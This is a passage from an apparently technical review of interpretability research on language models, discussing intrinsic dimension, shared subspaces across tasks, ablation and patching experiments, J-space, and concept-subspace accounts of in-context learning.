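Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. At each layer they applied the model's final matrix to the activation to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. They also measured the dimension of each perceptron's output, which typically rose to a peak in the middle of the network, then fell. Accuracy often jumped at the peak or just after it. The dimension of the residual stream changed more gradually, as expected of a running sum. With more examples in the prompt, the dimension at the last layer was lower.

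Fine-tuning makes the activations group by answer. Doimo and colleagues found that, after the peak in the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, four or five large clusters held more than 70% of the questions. Within these clusters, over 90% of the questions had the same answer letter.

The multiple-choice format alone would lower the dimension. If a model moved each activation to one of four points, one for each answer letter, the activations would span at most three dimensions. This would happen whether or not its answers were right, so a low dimension in the last layers shows that the model has settled on an answer, but not that the answer is correct. The accuracy results fit this. Within the Llama family, a lower dimension at the last layer went with higher accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied widely between datasets. When Joshi and colleagues compared only models that beat the baseline,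 the correlation disappeared.

The timing also depends on the task. On arithmetic problems without answer options, the larger Pythia models began answering correctly just after the dimension reached a low point, not a peak.

### Changes during training

Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of last-layer activations collapses, expands and then contracts as OLMo-2 and Pythia models train. During the collapse, the models produced repetitive text. As the effective rank then grew two- to threefold, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data, but this match stopped improving when the contraction began. Accuracy on the factual questions in TriviaQA rose mostly during the contraction, while accuracy on the multiple-choice science questions in SciQ rose throughout the expansion and contraction.

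Factual answers improve during the contraction, which is some of the best evidence that compression helps, but the contraction could be a by-product of learning rare words late, while the models improve for other reasons. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small linear model that learned to assign inputs to classes. The model learned the common classes first. It had fewer dimensions than classes, so when it later learned the rare ones, it reused the directions it already had, and the strongest grew fastest. When the researchers made all classes equally common, or gave the model enough dimensions, the contraction disappeared. In language models too, some words are far more common than others, and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

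Later training can raise or lower the effective rank. In the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3.1, fine-tuning on instructions and training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses both raised it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then lowered it. This last stage also made answers more reliable but less varied, as the model became more likely to solve a competition maths problem within 16 attempts but less likely to solve it within 256.

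Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2-1B from different points in pretraining on the same set of conversations. Copies with more pretraining had a higher effective rank and fitted the fine-tuning data better, but they did no better on a different, out-of-distribution set. This result favours low dimension, but the difference in pretraining length could also have affected how well the copies adapted.

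### Why fewer dimensions could help, and why more could

The statistical argument for low dimension is that a classifier or regression has fewer weights to estimate. Suppose a regression predicts a property from D coordinates, using n examples whose labels contain noise with variance σ². If n is much larger than D, errors in the estimated weights add about σ²D/n to the expected squared error. With 1,000 examples, that is 1% of the noise variance for 10 coordinates and 10% for 100. Using fewer coordinates helps only if the discarded directions contained little that the task needs.

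High dimension can help because it lets a linear classifier draw more distinctions. For example, a film review can have favourable or unfavourable wording (s = 1 or −1) and be sincere or sarcastic (t = 1 or −1). The reviewer's real opinion is the product st, since sarcastic praise is criticism. If the activations contain only s and t, the four kinds of review form the corners of a square, with the favourable opinions at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the unfavourable ones. If the network adds a third coordinate equal to st, a plane can separate them. The reviews still differ in only two ways, but the linear dimension has risen from 2 to 3.

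The extra coordinate also makes it easier for a linear classifier to fit noise in a small training set. Once the four points no longer lie in one plane, the classifier can separate any grouping of them, including a meaningless one.

### Whether compression produces generalisation

These arguments may explain why Valeriani and colleagues found the most useful activations where dimension was low, while Cheng and colleagues found them first where it was high. Valeriani and colleagues compared nearest neighbours. Irrelevant directions add to the distance between two activations, so this test favours layers that have removed them. Cheng and colleagues trained classifiers, which can learn to ignore irrelevant directions and benefit from additional distinctions. Valeriani and colleagues also averaged activations over all positions, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last token.

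Cheng and colleagues' classifiers stayed accurate in later layers, after the dimension had fallen, so their results don't show that transfer requires high dimension. The model may need a high-dimensional stage to compute the relevant distinctions, but it can apparently keep them in fewer dimensions afterwards.

Low dimension isn't sufficient for generalisation either. Dimension is low when a trained model reads shuffled words, and early in training, when the model can only repeat itself. Across these studies, dimension varies with the text, the layer and the stage of training, and the same change in dimension accompanies better performance in one comparison and worse in another. Nearly all the evidence is correlational, so it can't establish that compression causes generalisation. Cheng and colleagues suggest constraining the dimension of individual layers to test for a causal link.

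Li and colleagues restricted activations to the ten directions with the most variance and tested the models on SciQ. Accuracy fell from 84% to 23% for Pythia-1B and from 97% to 16% for OLMo-2-7B. Both results are no better than guessing among four options. When they removed only those ten directions, accuracy stayed close to the original, at 85% and 97%. The directions with the most variance were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the task. A study that looks for shared subspaces among each task's top ten components could miss the directions that determine the answers.

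## The view that many tasks use the same few directions

The SciQ result suggests that high variance is a poor guide to what a model needs. To show that tasks depend on common directions, researchers have to remove those directions and test whether performance falls on many tasks. Shao and colleagues did this with their DecodeShare method. They propose that the model's choice of each next token depends on one small subspace. If so, removing that subspace should reduce performance even on tasks that were not used to find it.

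### How DecodeShare finds shared directions

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates its answer one token at a time. Shao and colleagues collected activations only from the second stage, because that is when the model makes the choices they wanted to explain. At a given layer, they:

1. ran the model on 128 prompts per task and recorded activations as it generated its answers;
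2. kept the same number of activations from each task and subtracted that task's average;
3. pooled the tasks and found the principal components that together held 95% of the variance;
4. calculated each component's share of each task's variance, which is vᵢ/(v₁ + … + vₖ) if vᵢ is the task's variance along component i and there are k components;
5. called a component shared if it held at least 0.1% of the variance in enough of the tasks.

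Pooling gives every task the same set of axes, which makes their variances comparable direction by direction.

At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the activations for eight tasks needed 2,989 of 4,096 components, but only 109 of these passed the threshold in all eight tasks. The activations are therefore high-dimensional, and only the shared part is small. Its size depends heavily on the threshold, with 2,353 components passing at 0.01% and only one at 1%.

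To check that the overlap wasn't a coincidence, Shao and colleagues repeated the count on two altered versions of the data. For one, they permuted the data within each task. For the other, they applied a random orthogonal transformation and estimated the components again. Both counts were near zero. Coincidence was already unlikely, though, because at most 1,000 components can each hold 0.1% of a task's variance. If every task had its own random 1,000 of the 2,989 components, fewer than one on average would reach that threshold in all eight tasks. Neither baseline tests the harder question of whether the tasks share these directions with everything else the model writes.

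The count also depends on the choice of tasks. With 13 tasks, no Llama-2 component passed in all of them, although 35 passed in at least eight. Shao and colleagues point out that a single unusual task can reduce the count to zero. In three other models, between 56 and 122 components passed in all 13 tasks.

Similar subject matter made little difference to how many components two tasks shared. Two mathematics tasks shared 157, against an average of 123 for pairs from different categories, but pairs within the commonsense, reasoning or science categories shared no more than mixed pairs did. General-purpose mechanisms would produce this pattern, but so would a common answer format.

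### Removing the shared directions

In the main test, Shao and colleagues removed 48 shared directions at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat while it was generating, but not while it processed the prompt. They counted the model as correct when it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other options.

| Task | Guessing | Intact model | 48 shared directions removed | 48 random directions removed |
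|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 53.3% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| PIQA | 50% | 69.1% | 52.7% | 69.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 51.5% | 26.5% | 51.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 51.2% | 27.2% | 51.8% |
| QASC | 12.5% | 48.9% | 13.7% | 49.5% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| StrategyQA | 50% | 49.6% | 52.8% | 49.6% |

Removing the shared directions lowered mean accuracy by 19.5 points, while removing the random ones hardly changed it. Accuracy on six of the seven tasks dropped to roughly chance. It rose slightly on StrategyQA, but this is not much of an exception because the intact model was already near chance on its yes-or-no questions.

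Random directions are a weak comparison, since 48 of them hold only about 1% of an activation's squared length. For a stricter test, Shao and colleagues removed 1,843 non-shared directions, nearly half of the space, to take away as much squared length as the shared ones held. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 51.7% in the intact model, 21.7% without the shared directions and 54.0% without the 1,843 others. On ARC-Challenge the figures were 47.4%, 27.0% and 46.5%. This is the best evidence that the shared directions matter for some reason other than how much squared length they hold.

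A subspace estimated partly from CommonsenseQA might contain directions that only CommonsenseQA uses. To check this, Shao and colleagues estimated the subspace from all tasks but one and tested it on the omitted task. When the model wrote out its answers, average accuracy over eight tasks fell from 27.4% to 15.1%, against 27.1% for a random control. When it only had to rank fixed answers, average accuracy fell from about 40% to 34%. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 4 points in this ranking test, compared with 30 in the table above. The tests may differ in other ways, such as the number of directions removed, but much of the 30-point drop could come from directions that only CommonsenseQA uses.

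The effect also appeared in larger models. At layer 56 of Llama-2-70B, removing the shared directions cut average accuracy on four tasks from 77% to 42%, while removing random directions left it at 76%.

It is less clear that there is one shared subspace. Shao and colleagues also looked for shared directions in activations from the last token of the prompt. Removing 48 of these during generation had almost no effect, which suggested that the important directions appear only once the model starts to answer. But in another comparison, removing 16 directions taken from either the prompt or generation cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 55.6% to about 36%. The generation directions did far more damage only on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems with written solutions, where removing them cut accuracy from 19.6% to 3.6%, while removing the prompt directions left it at 19.1%. The two subspaces were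 far from aligned in all four models where they measured the angles, with mean principal angles of 72° to 82°. Removing largely different subspaces may therefore do the same damage to multiple-choice answers.

The estimated subspace also depends on how the model chooses each token. In the main experiments, it always chose the most probable one. When it sampled from its probabilities instead, the estimated subspace at layer 10 rotated by an average of 57° to 71°, depending on how random the sampling was.

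### Reasoning, or a signal for producing answers

These ablations show that many tasks depend on the shared directions, but not what the directions contribute. They might carry out steps of reasoning, or only help the model produce an answer computed elsewhere.

Shao and colleagues argue against the second possibility. They divided a 32-dimensional shared subspace at layer 10 into a 3-dimensional "readout" part and a 29-dimensional core. Removing all 32 dimensions cut accuracy from 44.1% to 28.5%. Removing only the core cut it to 27.3%, while removing only the readout part left it at 44.9%. Linear probes also detected digits, equation symbols and words that mark steps of reasoning much better from the core than from the readout part. But the core has nearly ten times as many dimensions, which gives it an advantage in both tests. A fairer comparison would remove three core dimensions at a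 time.

In a second check, the researchers changed the answer labels. Removing the shared directions lowered performance by 11.7 points when the model answered with a letter and by 10.9 when it answered "Option A" or "Option B". Performance still fell by 7.8 points when the researchers scored the full text of each option, so the directions do more than select a letter.

Other results suggest that the shared directions are involved in producing answers. Shao and colleagues used the model's final matrix to see which tokens the shared directions at layer 28 promote. These directions aligned more strongly than non-shared ones with newlines (0.37 against 0.20), phrases that frame an answer (0.28 against 0.21) and digits (0.31 against 0.26), but not with words expressing sentiment. Newlines and answer phrases occur in worked answers on almost any subject. Without the shared directions, Llama-2's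 average answer grew from 93 to 144 tokens, and the proportion of answers that ended properly fell from 91% to 45%. Bad formatting can't explain most of the lost accuracy, though, because constraining the form of the final answer raised accuracy only from 15.1% to 16.4%.

In a patching experiment, Shao and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly until they removed the shared directions, then put the missing component back. Restoring it at every step always brought back the answer, because this undoes the ablation. They also tried components recorded from other questions. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options, the question's own component restored 75% of the lost answers at layer 10 of Llama-2, and another question's restored 79%. Components from different tasks worked equally well. On open-ended maths and coding problems, a component from another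 step of the same answer worked nearly as well as the original.

Shao and colleagues conclude that patching restores a shared decision channel rather than copying an answer. But if a component from an unrelated question works as well as the original, the component can't carry much information about the question. The model must get the information that identifies the right answer from other directions, or from results it stored while processing the prompt.

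A near-constant signal would explain both the ablation and the patching results. Suppose that activations along a shared direction are always close to 10, varying by about 1 from question to question. Principal component analysis picks up only the variation, because centring removes the average. Ablation, however, subtracts the whole projection, including the average, so later layers receive 0 instead of about 10 and performance falls on every task. Patching in the component from any other question brings the value back to about 10, which restores performance.

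Replacing the component with its average, instead of zero, would test this explanation. If accuracy did not fall, the tasks would need only the constant part. In their study of logical inference, Kean and Boix-Adsera centre their ablations on an average activation in this way. All tasks would still depend on a constant signal, but it couldn't explain transfer, because it would carry nothing learned on one task that could help with another.

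The first of three complications for this explanation is that Llama-2 does little better than guessing on AQuA. It scored 18% in one of the forced-choice tests and 24% in another, where guessing would give 20%. Some of the "restored" answers may have been lucky guesses from a habit of favouring one letter, which a component from any question could restore. The experiment would be more informative on a task the model can do.

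The result also changes with depth. At layer 24, a component from another question restored only 36% of the lost answers in Llama-2, compared with 58% for the original component. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 25% and 100%. The shared component in later layers therefore depends on the question and may include the answer the model has chosen. Kean and Boix-Adsera similarly describe an output channel that logic shares with other tasks only in the final layers.

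Finally, the signal matters well before the model states its answer. When Shao and colleagues removed the shared directions during only the middle third of each maths solution, accuracy fell from 25% to 6%. Removing them during only the last third lowered it to 12.5%. This rules out a switch that acts only on the final answer, but not a constant signal that the model needs at every step.

At layer 10, then, the evidence fits a general signal for producing text better than it fits shared reasoning. An experiment on steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to push a model towards a particular answer, is consistent with this. About 40% of these vectors' length lay in the shared subspace. When Shao and colleagues removed that part, the vectors lost less than a fifth of their effect on two tasks and became more effective on a third. Most of their effect on the model's answers apparently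 came from outside the shared directions.

### The same reasoning in six surface forms

All of those tasks present questions in similar ways, which makes it hard to separate shared reasoning from shared format. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, kept the reasoning fixed and varied the format. They expressed 18 concepts in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. The concepts included proportional reasoning, set intersection and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q). They wrote three examples of each concept in each format and ran the resulting 324 texts through five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

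In the full activations, the distance between two activations correlated more strongly with a difference in format (0.43 to 0.53) than with a difference in concept (0.10 to 0.20). Yuan and Su then averaged each concept's activations over all formats and examples, and took the top ten principal components of the 18 averages. In the subspace spanned by these components, the correlation with concept rose to 0.32 to 0.37, and the correlation with format fell to 0.12 or less.

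Ten dimensions is a modest reduction, because 18 averages can span at most 17. The ten components held 85–87% of the variance among the averages, and would have held 59% if the variance had been spread evenly. The stronger correlation is also partly a result of the method, which chooses directions that separate these particular concepts. Yuan and Su addressed this by finding the subspace with half of the concepts and testing it on the other half. In Mistral-7B, the correlation for the new concepts was still 0.33, but a probe identified only 36% of them correctly, compared with 71% when all the concepts had helped to define the subspace. The structure therefore generalises only partly beyond the concepts used to find it.

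To find out whether the models use these directions, Yuan and Su replaced part of the activation for one format with the matching part from another format of the same problem. They then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

| Part replaced | Top ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | about 99% |
| Ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| Ten directions with the most variance | 60–74% |
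| Whole activation | 44–56% |

Yuan and Su interpret the 90–96% as evidence that ten dimensions are causally sufficient for reasoning across formats. But random directions preserved even more, so a high score in this test can't show that a subspace carries the reasoning. Directions with no effect on the output would score 100%. Yuan and Su respond that removing the concept directions does change the output, but the change was small compared with the effect of removing just five directions that encode format. A more direct test would be to patch in a different concept and see whether the output changes to match it.

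Even if that test succeeded, it would support a narrower claim than that tasks share common machinery. The ten directions are shared between formats of the same reasoning problem, and activations along them differ between kinds of reasoning. The directions also consist entirely of differences between averages, whereas Shao and colleagues subtracted each task's average before looking for shared directions. The two studies therefore measure different parts of the activations, so neither result confirms the other.

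### J-space is sparse, not low-dimensional

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a third candidate for machinery that many tasks share. This is a set of representations that Claude models can put into words, keep active on request and use in many kinds of reasoning. The paper compares the set to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

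Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change to an activation at one layer affects the model's final activations, at the same token position and at later ones. Averaging this effect over 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J for each layer. Multiplying J by the model's final matrix W gives WJ, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. They call these rows J-lens vectors. J-space is the set of all points made by adding up a small number of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

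Despite its name, J-space is not a subspace. Suppose a three-dimensional space has three J-lens vectors at right angles, and only one can be active at a time. Every point of J-space then lies on one of three rays. Each ray is one-dimensional, but together they span all three dimensions. A real model has more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and from about 38% of the way through the network, where the workspace begins, these vectors spread out to span most of the residual stream.

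J-space is also small in that only about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical token, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. But the active vectors change with the context, so researchers have no fixed set of 25 directions to remove. Principal component analysis could easily miss this structure, because each vector contributes little variance and is active only some of the time. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that J-space captures something significant in models, whether or not it resembles a global workspace. Neither its significance nor the comparison with a global workspace depends on J-space having few dimensions.

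Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks need J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. This barely affected sentiment classification, grammar judgements or the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Performance fell sharply on translation, analogies, summaries and questions that need two steps of reasoning, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropping well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. The removal hurt performance on maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps.

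This pattern differs sharply from the result in Llama-2, where removing the shared directions reduced multiple-choice accuracy to guessing. The two experiments used different models and different ablations, and the J-space ablation spared the next word, which protects the model's ability to state an answer. Even so, J-space and the subspace that Shao and colleagues found probably differ.

J-space provides direct evidence that different tasks can use the same direction. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, then exchanged the J-lens vector for "France" with the one for "China". The same exchange changed all three answers to the correct ones for China. These three tasks share a representation of France, which each uses in a different way. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced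 the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for numbers, and most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in J-space.

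## The view that tasks are coordinates in a shared space of concepts

Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to three different questions because all three depended on the same concept. A broader claim is that tasks differ in only a few hidden quantities, which the model infers from the prompt and represents as coordinates. A new task would then be a new point in a space the model already uses.

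Suppose three tasks each involve scoring a film review. The first score measures how favourable the review is (s), the second how formal it is (t), and the third how well it would suit a newspaper, which might be 0.8s + 0.6t. These tasks are the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6) on a plane. A model that already represents s and t needs to find only two numbers to learn any task whose score is a weighted sum of them. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* uses a similar picture, in which a hidden variable determines the task behind each text and the model has to infer that variable's value.

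### A linear model of related tasks

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, make the idea precise with linear regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct output is y = w·x, where the d weights in w define the task. They assume that the weights for every task have the form

w = Uβ

where U is a d × r matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length one, and β is a list of r numbers, with r much smaller than d. All the tasks have the same U, and only β differs between them. The output is then

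y = (Uβ)·x = β·(Uᵀx) = β·z

where z = Uᵀx holds the input's r concept coordinates. For the film reviews, z is (s, t). A learner that knows U can replace each input's d numbers with r coordinates, and then estimate β instead of w.

To see why this helps, suppose a learner estimates p weights by least squares from n examples. The coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and the labels contain noise with variance σ². If Z is the n × p table of coordinates and ε is the list of label errors, the errors in the estimated weights are (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε, and their covariance is σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹. For Gaussian coordinates, the average of (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ is the identity matrix divided by n − p − 1. Each weight therefore has an expected squared error of σ²/(n − p − 1), and the errors of the p weights add up:

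excess error = σ²p/(n − p − 1)

This error excludes the noise that no learner can avoid. The formula holds when p is at most n − 2, and it is a special case of a result that *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves for any number of weights.

With 2,000 examples, a learner that estimates 1,000 weights has an excess error of about σ², the noise variance. If the tasks differ in only 10 known coordinates, the excess error is 10σ²/1,989, or about 0.005σ². The simpler approximation σ²p/n, for p weights and n examples, would give only 0.5σ² for the 1,000 weights.

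The advantage is even greater with as few examples as a prompt usually contains. Without noise, 12 examples are more than enough to determine 10 coordinates exactly, but infinitely many settings of 4,096 weights would fit the same examples. By Belkin and colleagues' formula, choosing the solution with the smallest weights leaves 99.7% of the variance in the outputs unexplained (1 − 12/4,096).

That figure would be the same if the true weights happened to lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, because it depends on the length of w, not its direction. The learner benefits only if it has access to the subspace, so a language model would have to learn the subspace during training before it could use it in a prompt. Tang and colleagues analyse a learner that isn't given the subspace and uses ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. They show that its prediction splits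 into a regression on the r concept coordinates and a leakage term from the other directions. The error in the concept coordinates depends on r, but their bound on the leakage grows with the total variance of the inputs outside the subspace, which usually increases with d.

### When a new task lies outside the subspace

A learner restricted to the concept coordinates can't learn every task. Suppose the weights for a new task are w = Uβ + v, where v is perpendicular to the subspace. If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, v·x is uncorrelated with the concept coordinates, so the learner can't distinguish it from label noise. Its expected squared error is

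(σ² + ‖v‖²)(1 + r/(n − r − 1))

More examples bring the second factor down towards 1, but they don't reduce ‖v‖². If w has length 1 and makes an angle of 30° with the subspace, ‖v‖² is sin² 30°, or 0.25. A quarter of the variance that w produces in the outputs then remains as error, however many examples the learner sees. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for a one-layer attention model in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*. The model's error depends on the angle between a new task and the subspace of its training tasks.

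In this model, the tasks determine the subspace but not the axes within it, because rotating the columns of U and adjusting β to match leaves every task unchanged. A coordinate therefore need not correspond to a concept people would name. Identifying an r-dimensional subspace from differences between tasks takes at least r tasks, since each task supplies only one vector of weights.

### Patching the concept subspace

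The linear model describes inputs and weights, and doesn't establish how a transformer works. Tang and colleagues use it to motivate the prediction that a few directions in a transformer's activations should carry most of the information about the task. They tested this on Llama-3-8B with 34 factual relations, such as country to capital. Each clean prompt had 12 examples of one relation, followed by a query. In a corrupted prompt, the examples showed no consistent relation, for instance because the answers were in the wrong order.

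They then ran the model on the corrupted prompt and replaced part of its last-token activation at layer 30 with the same part from the clean run on the same query.

| Part copied from the clean run | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| Everything outside the subspace | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 65.5% |

With clean prompts and no patching, accuracy was 66.0%. Patching less than 2% of the dimensions therefore recovered 79% of the difference in accuracy between clean and corrupted prompts, while patching the other 98% recovered none. Tang and colleagues also call the 40.0% a zero-shot baseline, so it is unclear whether those prompts contained scrambled examples or no examples.

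The result was similar in Qwen2.5-7B. Patching 45 of its 3,584 dimensions raised accuracy from 32.5% to 53.0%, compared with 57.0% for clean prompts. Patching all the other dimensions lowered accuracy to 21.0%.

However, the rest of the activation carries some useful information. In another test on the same relations, Tang and colleagues measured how the examples in a prompt changed Llama's activation, then added only part of that change to a run without examples. With 12 examples, accuracy was 58% using the part outside the subspace, about 66% using the part inside it, and 75% with the full prompt. They conclude that the subspace carries most, but not all, of the recoverable information about the task.

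### Whether the subspace encodes the task or the answer

These results show that the 73 directions matter at layer 30, but the directions may encode the answer to each query instead of the task. Tang and colleagues paired each prompt's activation with the vector in the model's final matrix that corresponds to the first token of the correct answer. They then kept the activation directions that covaried most strongly with these answer vectors, up to 98% of the total squared covariance. This method favours directions that predict the answer. Layer 30 is also close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, so the model may already have computed its answer by then. Patching from a clean run on the same query could simply copy that answer.

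The number of dimensions also shows that at least some of the subspace's directions describe something other than which relation the prompt calls for, such as the difference between Paris and Rome. Differences between the averages of 34 relations span at most 33 dimensions, but the estimated subspace had between 68 and 73 in most runs, and still had 61 or 62 when the researchers used more data.

The mismatch is larger in a translation experiment, where the examples showed whether to translate English words into French or Spanish. A single direction can separate two rules, but the method found a subspace of 92 dimensions. Replacing the activation's component in this subspace switched the output language in about two-thirds of trials, almost as often as replacing the whole activation (72%). The output language would also switch if the subspace carried the translated word itself.

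The layers at which replacement works fit the same explanation. When Tang and colleagues repeated the replacement at every layer for the factual relations, replacing the whole activation began to work in the middle of the network, at an earlier layer than replacing only the subspace. Information about the task was therefore present before the estimated subspace could capture it. Hendel and colleagues also took their task vectors from intermediate layers, using a dummy query so that the vectors couldn't contain the answer.

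To test whether the concept component encodes the relation or the answer, an experimenter could take it from a prompt that asks for the capital of France and patch it into one that asks about Italy. The model should answer "Rome" if the component encodes the relation, and "Paris" if it encodes the answer.

The best evidence that the coordinates are estimates of the task is how they change with the number of examples. For eight relations, Tang and colleagues drew 50 different sets of examples and measured how far each set moved the activation within the subspace. With one example, the coordinates depended heavily on which example was used, but they became more consistent as the number of examples rose to ten, with most of the change occurring by four. A regression on noisy examples would behave this way, but so would a model that simply became more confident of its answer.

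### How widely the concept subspace is shared

Tang and colleagues also tried to make the model follow a different relation from the one in its prompt. They replaced part of its activation with the same part from a run on the other relation, and compared subspaces of equal dimension.

| Subspace replaced | Model gives the other relation's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Learned from these relations | 58.8% |
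| Random | 2.3% |
| Learned from an unrelated task | 3.3% |

That the unrelated subspace failed shows that the effect doesn't come from directions that matter for every task. This makes the 58.8% more convincing, but it is also evidence against a single concept space for all tasks. If the tasks were points in one such space, directions learned from other tasks should have worked at least partly. Their failure fits better with a separate subspace for each group of related tasks. It could also mean that the directions encode possible answers, since directions that separate the names of languages would help little in choosing between cities.

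Tang and colleagues don't claim that one subspace explains all in-context learning. To test for sharing within their group of 34 relations, they could estimate the subspace from 33 and patch it on the remaining one. If this worked, it would show that a new task can use existing coordinates, though patching can also change the output through directions the model doesn't normally use.

If tasks are simple operations on shared coordinates, the coordinates of an answer should be predictable from those of its query. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, tested this in six models and six tasks, including antonyms and capitals. For each of the 30 principal components with the most variance, they used regression to predict the answer word's position along that component from the positions of the query word and the separator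 between the two words. For the best three components, the regression explained 65% to 99% of the variance in the answers' positions, and almost none when they shuffled the answers.

Changing the activation along those three components usually changed the model's answer, whereas equally large changes along the three worst-fitting components rarely did. But the words in each example also share a location in the prompt, so activations that vary with location could produce a good fit even if no operation turns a query into its answer. Shuffling would remove that fit too.

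### A shared subspace with over a thousand dimensions

Coordinates can also represent the concept a model has to name, rather than the rule it has to follow. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* studies such coordinates with a reverse dictionary task. Given "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the model should answer "moon". The test used 1,854 everyday objects, and Llama-3.1-70B answered 75% of queries correctly with one example in the prompt and 88% with 24.

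The researchers took the principal components that held 95% of the variance at each layer and measured their overlap between layers. The main directions changed quickly from layer to layer up to about layer 40 of 80, then stayed similar for most of the remaining layers. They then used generalised canonical correlation analysis, which finds a set of directions in each layer along which the queries have nearly the same positions as in the other layers. To decide how many directions to keep, they scrambled the order of the queries separately in each layer and counted only directions that aligned better than those in the scrambled data.

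The resulting subspace had about 1,180 of the model's 8,192 dimensions. The number of components needed for 95% of the variance, a measure of linear dimension, rose sharply in the layers where this stable, shared structure appeared. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that useful linguistic information appears in a high-dimensional phase. The number of components cannot exceed 1,853, one fewer than the number of objects in the sample.

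A large number of dimensions is consistent with the regression argument, where the small number r is the number of quantities that distinguish the tasks. The coordinates in this case have to distinguish pancakes from guitars and more than a thousand other objects within a single task.

Several interventions suggest that Llama uses this subspace. When the descriptions in the examples were corrupted, patching in the clean component around layer 40 restored 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct word. It restored 88% when the example answers were corrupted and 98% when the query was. Keeping only the subspace preserved near-normal performance at most layers. Removing it lowered the log-probability by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers, a loss of over 60% of the word's probability. The model did not fail completely, so it can get some of the same information from other directions.

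The effects were weaker in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-3B, random subspaces of the same dimension often did as well as the estimated one. The researchers suggest that larger models rely more on an abstract conceptual subspace, but the comparison with random subspaces also becomes harder to pass as the model shrinks:

| Model | Activation dimensions | Dimensions of the estimated subspace | Average share of squared length in a random subspace of that size |
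|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 1,245 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 1,292 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 1,537 | 75% |

A random subspace that holds three-quarters of an activation will transfer most of the activation's information, so the apparent effect of scale may come partly from the size of the random subspace used as a control. Comparing the models using subspaces that take up the same fraction of each activation would help to separate the effect of scale from that of subspace size.

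The most direct evidence for reusable coordinates comes from moving concepts between prompts. The researchers took the difference between the activations for two objects under one set of examples, rotated it into the subspace for a different set, and added it to the activation there. They computed the rotation from other objects, so it couldn't encode this particular pair. Adding the rotated difference moved the model's prediction towards the intended object by up to 17 units of log-odds, nearly as much as a difference taken from the same prompt. Objects therefore keep much of their arrangement when the examples change.

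This result shows sharing between layers and between sets of examples, but not between tasks. The researchers repeated the analysis on antonyms, capitals, the countries of landmarks and the locations of national parks. A stable subspace appeared in the middle layers for every task, but they estimated each task's subspace separately. The tasks might follow the same pattern of development without sharing any directions. Measuring the principal angles between the five subspaces would show whether they do share directions.

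### Testing whether a coordinate is reusable

A coordinate can help a model generalise only if it means the same thing in different situations. An ordinary linear probe doesn't test whether it does. In Olah's network with a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape, a probe for "red" trained on data without triangles would fail on red triangles.

The cross-condition generalisation score measures this by testing a probe on combinations that were absent from its training data. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applied it to a learning task with a hidden rule. In each trial, the model saw one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chose left or right. A correct choice earned $25 or $5, depending on the word. Which choice was correct also depended on which of two hidden contexts was active. The context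 switched without warning every 15 to 32 trials, reversing the correct response to every word. After one mistake on "baf", a model that inferred the switch could immediately change its response to "teq" as well, while a model that learned each word separately would first have to make a mistake on "teq".

Zeng and Wang sorted the activations into eight conditions, one for each combination of context, correct response and reward. They trained a linear classifier to identify the context, using three of the four conditions from each context, and tested it on the remaining two. The score is the average accuracy over all 16 ways of choosing the held-out conditions. A score of 1 means the classifier always identifies the context correctly in the held-out conditions, and guessing gives 0.5.

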